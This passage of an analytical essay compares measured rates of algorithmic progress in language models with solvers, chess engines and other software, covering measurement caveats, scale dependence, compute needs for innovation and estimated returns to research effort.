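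Some classic and machine learning algorithms improved faster. Integer programming improved by 1.90× a year between 1991 and 2007, and image recognition by 1.7× a year between 2012 and 2019. The highest experimental rate for language models is only slightly higher, at 2.1× a year, and it is extrapolated from small runs to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Solvers once improved even faster on the hardest integer programs, with problems that had taken CPLEX 5.0 more than 27 hours speeding up by 3.5× a year for five years.

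The comparison changes when progress is measured in seconds, as it is in most solver tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or 2.5× a year. That is faster than the 1.90× for integer programming and the 2.04× for the production-planning model that the President's council made famous. But the gain depends on which chip the analyst uses for the rerun, as it does for linear programming on GPUs. Gundlach's rival estimate, a 75-fold fall in cost, is only 1.9× a year.

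### Observational estimates against older records

Rating lists for chess engines are the best older counterpart to the observational studies of language models. In both cases, analysts know how fast results improved and have to subtract what extra computation contributed. They then convert the remaining improvement to an equivalent amount of computation, using 2^(ΔE/d) for chess and exp(Δb/k) in Ho, Denain and colleagues' study. The two formulas are the same apart from the units, and both d and k measure how much extra computation improves results.

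The two estimates are therefore fragile in the same way. With a smaller d or k, software accounts for more of the improvement. Lowering d from 100 points to 30 raises the chess rate from 1.00× to 2.24× a year, and replacing the Llama 2 models' k (0.20) with that of the Llama 3.1 models (0.12) raises the language rate from 4× to 20×. The central figures still show faster progress for language models, but a rate of 6× from this method deserves about as much trust as Grace's 1.33× for chess, and much less than a solver timing.

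Scher's 16× a year counts only the models that reached each score with the least compute. It is therefore most comparable to the results on SAT instances that Marques-Silva picked to illustrate progress, which ranged from 1.19× to 31× a year. Both show how fast improvement can be in favourable cases.

### Which rankings survive the uncertainty

Even at 1.5× a year, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' wider interval, language models would have improved faster than the median textbook family at all three sizes, linear programming since 2001 and the central estimates for SAT. They would also have improved faster than integer programming since 2001 if the comparison leaves out problems that old solvers could not finish. Counting those problems as if they took a hundred times the time limit raises the integer programming rate to 1.57×, slightly above the language model rate.

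The other rankings are less certain. At 1.5×, the low end of their interval, language models would be slightly behind Stockfish between 2013 and 2021 and clearly behind linear and integer programming in the 1990s. The interval for image recognition starts lower, at 1.4×, and overlaps so much with the one for language that it is unclear which improved faster. On recipes alone, language models don't rank above SAT solvers.

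These intervals don't cover every possible error. Whitfill's argument about selection bias, taken at face value, would lower Ho and colleagues' rate to 1.12×, the same as linear programming since 2001, but the evidence for so large a correction is weak. On paper, 14% of textbook families improved by more than 11× a year, faster than every machine learning estimate in the table except Scher's. Most of those families went from impossible to possible, so their rates don't measure computation that anyone saved.

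### Mismatches that remain

Solvers have no counterpart to better training data. In Patel and Han's small runs, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applied to Ho and colleagues' 2.8× a year, better methods alone would give about 1.4× a year, the Moore's law rate. The split may not apply to larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, though the best new one was claimed to give a tenfold gain.

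Data and methods are also hard to separate in principle. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that even reinforcement learning for language models, which looks like a pure advance in algorithms, owes much to data. A program that learns by trial and error must sometimes succeed in order to learn, and better data had produced models that sometimes succeeded. Among the older fields, only chess has a similar difficulty, because Stockfish's networks now learn from hundreds of billions of positions.

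Measuring training in FLOPs has the opposite effect, making machine learning progress look slower by comparison. Running the same steps in faster code improves a solver's time in a rerun but doesn't change a training method's FLOP count. FLOP counts also miss reliability. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with the older optimizer SGD when each training step used more than 128 texts. Solver tests penalize this kind of failure by lowering a program's score for every unsolved problem, whereas analysts running training experiments look for settings that work before counting FLOPs.

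A score threshold is also a looser standard than an exact answer. An integer programming solver has to prove that its answer is optimal, whereas a language model only has to score as well as an older one on particular tests. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, points out that the compute needed to beat a narrow benchmark can fall sharply while the compute needed to beat a broader one hardly changes.

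The machine learning series are also short. The longest covers about eleven years and starts around AlexNet, when the field had just had a breakthrough. Linear programming also improved quickly for more than a decade before it slowed, and a similar slowdown in machine learning would not yet be visible in most of these studies. Analysts also tend to pick fields already known for fast progress, which affects every row of the table except the three for textbook algorithms.

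### Gains that grow with size

Larger problems have seen faster progress in every field where researchers have compared sizes.

| Field | Smaller problems | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Median textbook family | 1.06× (1 thousand items) | 1.28× (1 billion items) |
| Factoring in theory, 1981–1996 | 1.02× (130 digits) | 1.45× (250 digits) |
| Linear programming, 1997–2001 | 1.23× (average model) | over 2.1× (over 500,000 constraints) |
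| SAT, 2007–2011 | 1.10× (at first under 1 second) | 1.31× (at first over 100 seconds) |
| Chess, 2021–2024 | 1.75× (ten-second games) | 2.4× (one-minute games) |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | about 1.3× (10¹⁶ FLOPs) | 2.1× (about 10²² FLOPs) |

The SAT row probably exaggerates the difference. Some formulas took the first solver a long time only by chance, and a second attempt would have been faster even without a better algorithm. The other rows don't have this flaw because they don't sort problems by how long they first took.

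This pattern makes many comparisons between fields unfair. Solver tests often leave out problems that the old program couldn't finish, so they measure progress on problems that are small by today's standards. The 2.1× for language models applies to the largest training runs of 2023. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over the period of only about 20×, less than the 32× from ten years of Moore's law.

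The choice of reference algorithm matters just as much in both fields. Changing it turns an improvement of 63% a year into zero for language models, and a gain into a loss for factoring a 100-digit number. "Three times a year" is therefore incomplete without the reference algorithm, the training budget and the period. A complete statement would be that, at 2023 training budgets, methods improved on LSTMs by about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023.

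Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones. That seems right as long as training budgets keep growing as before. If they stop growing, the progress that comes from applying old inventions at larger scale stops too.

### Why algorithms have often kept pace with hardware

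In their survey of earlier work, Ho and colleagues describe algorithmic progress in linear programming, SAT and game playing as on par with Moore's law. In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson found it puzzling that algorithms and chips improve at similar rates, because large, closely coordinated companies develop chips, while algorithms come mostly from small groups working on their own problems.

"Similar" is a loose description, though. If hardware improves 1,000-fold in 20 years, a field whose algorithms improve half as fast on a logarithmic scale gains about 32-fold, and one whose algorithms improve twice as fast gains a million-fold. Both would count as roughly comparable to hardware. Linear programming is a more striking case because algorithms and hardware slowed down together. From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms contributed 1.66× a year and faster machines 1.59×. From 2001 to 2020,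 the figures were 1.12× and 1.16×.

Hanson considered several explanations and preferred the idea that researchers always have plenty of candidate algorithms and need fast computers to explore them. A variant is that people already know better algorithms, but these only help on bigger machines. Another possibility is that digital technologies improve faster because they lend themselves to formal reasoning, though many of them don't improve nearly this fast. Better software tools may help both chip designers and programmers, or better algorithms may make each new generation of chips possible, but neither explanation fits the usual accounts of how these fields advance.

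The variant fits SAT and chess badly, because newer methods in both fields also do well on old machines. On a computer from 1999, modern SAT solvers finished 92 of 200 formulas on average, compared with 41 for solvers from around 2003. Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from about 1997, almost a decade before ordinary PC programs did. Those machines could have run the better algorithms, but nobody had written them yet.

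For language models, the variant does better because most of the Transformer's lead over LSTMs appears only in large runs. Epoch AI adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. Forethought considers this moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress won't work if compute keeps growing.

Hanson's main proposal also implies that progress on sequential algorithms, which run one step at a time, should slow while parallel algorithms keep improving, because ordinary processors had stopped speeding up as quickly as before and parallel hardware had not. The slowdown in linear programming fits this prediction. Tontici found that parallel algorithms have improved for more problems than sequential ones, but this has been true since the 1980s, before processors slowed. Many textbook problems also already have optimal algorithms, which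 would slow progress on them regardless of hardware.

### How much compute new ideas take

If researchers need hardware to find better algorithms, the experiments behind those algorithms should use a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) checks this for 36 innovations used to train two openly available language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it reports the total FLOPs used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

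FLOPs per innovation grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), excluding innovations that needed almost no computation. Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year. Computing performance per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. This seems to support Hanson, but researchers may use more compute simply because they have it.

Half of the innovations would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, and half with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. A quarter used negligible compute, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, which splits a model's memory needs across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. All the experiments in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 ×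 10¹⁹ FLOPs, slightly less than the single $73 nanochat run of January 2026.

These totals understate how much compute the research used because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which can require a lot of it. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI researcher Alex Paino has described many changes that look good in small runs and then fail in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Barnett also notes that the totals could overstate how much compute was needed, since researchers with less of it would have used it more carefully. Compute therefore probably speeds up the search for better training methods, but many of the important ideas didn't need much of it.

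Chess provides more direct evidence that testing capacity matters. *Estimating Idea Production* relates Stockfish's efficiency, which grew 55% a year from 2013 to 2024, to the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform. At a given level of efficiency, progress was about 31% faster with twice as many tests. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but causation may partly run the other way, because contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas.

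### Returns to research effort

Another possible common cause is that both fields absorbed a growing amount of research effort. Economists often describe the link between effort and progress with a formula due to Charles Jones:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^(−β).

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio, r, is the return to research effort. If r is 1, doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency.

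Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. They measured effort on Stockfish by the number of tests, and effort on the other four by the number of authors publishing on the subject. The growth in authors below follows from their simplest estimates of r, which divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

| Field | Efficiency per year | Growth in effort per year | Return r (90% interval) |
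|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5× | 89% | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (samples), 2015–2019 | 2.1× | 58% | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 1.55× | 23% | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| SAT, 1997–2018 | 1.41× | 9% | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.12× | 8% | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

On a logarithmic scale, image recognition improved more than eight times as fast as linear programming, but the number of authors working on it also grew almost nine times as fast. The simple estimates of r are nearly the same, at 1.45 and 1.51. If they are right, image recognition improved faster because far more people started working on it, and its ideas were no easier to find.

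The author counts are a crude measure, however. For image recognition, they cover only papers that also concern deep learning, a label that hardly existed before 2012. This low starting count inflates the measured growth in research effort and so lowers the estimated return.

The high return for SAT is also poorly supported. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho assumed that solvers had improved at the Moore's law rate because Fichte and colleagues described algorithmic progress as at least as important as hardware progress. Using Grace's rate of 1.24× a year instead lowers the simple estimate from 4.2 to 2.6.

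Every estimate except the one for Stockfish relies on a single measured rate of progress, and the intervals are so wide that the returns could easily be the same in most of these fields. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, summarises the returns as about 1.25. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimate only about 0.25 for the whole US economy, so effort seems to produce more progress in software than elsewhere.

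For AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the return on research effort at about 1. It divides the growth rate of efficiency, which triples each year, by the growth rate of staff and computing, which roughly triples too. Epoch AI's guess that efficiency grows 10× a year would raise the return to 2.1, while Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1× a year would lower it to 0.7. Epoch AI also warns that such estimates include gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work. Research effort has also become harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

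Staff and compute grew together at the leading companies, so their effects are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that companies randomly vary how much staff and compute they give research teams, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
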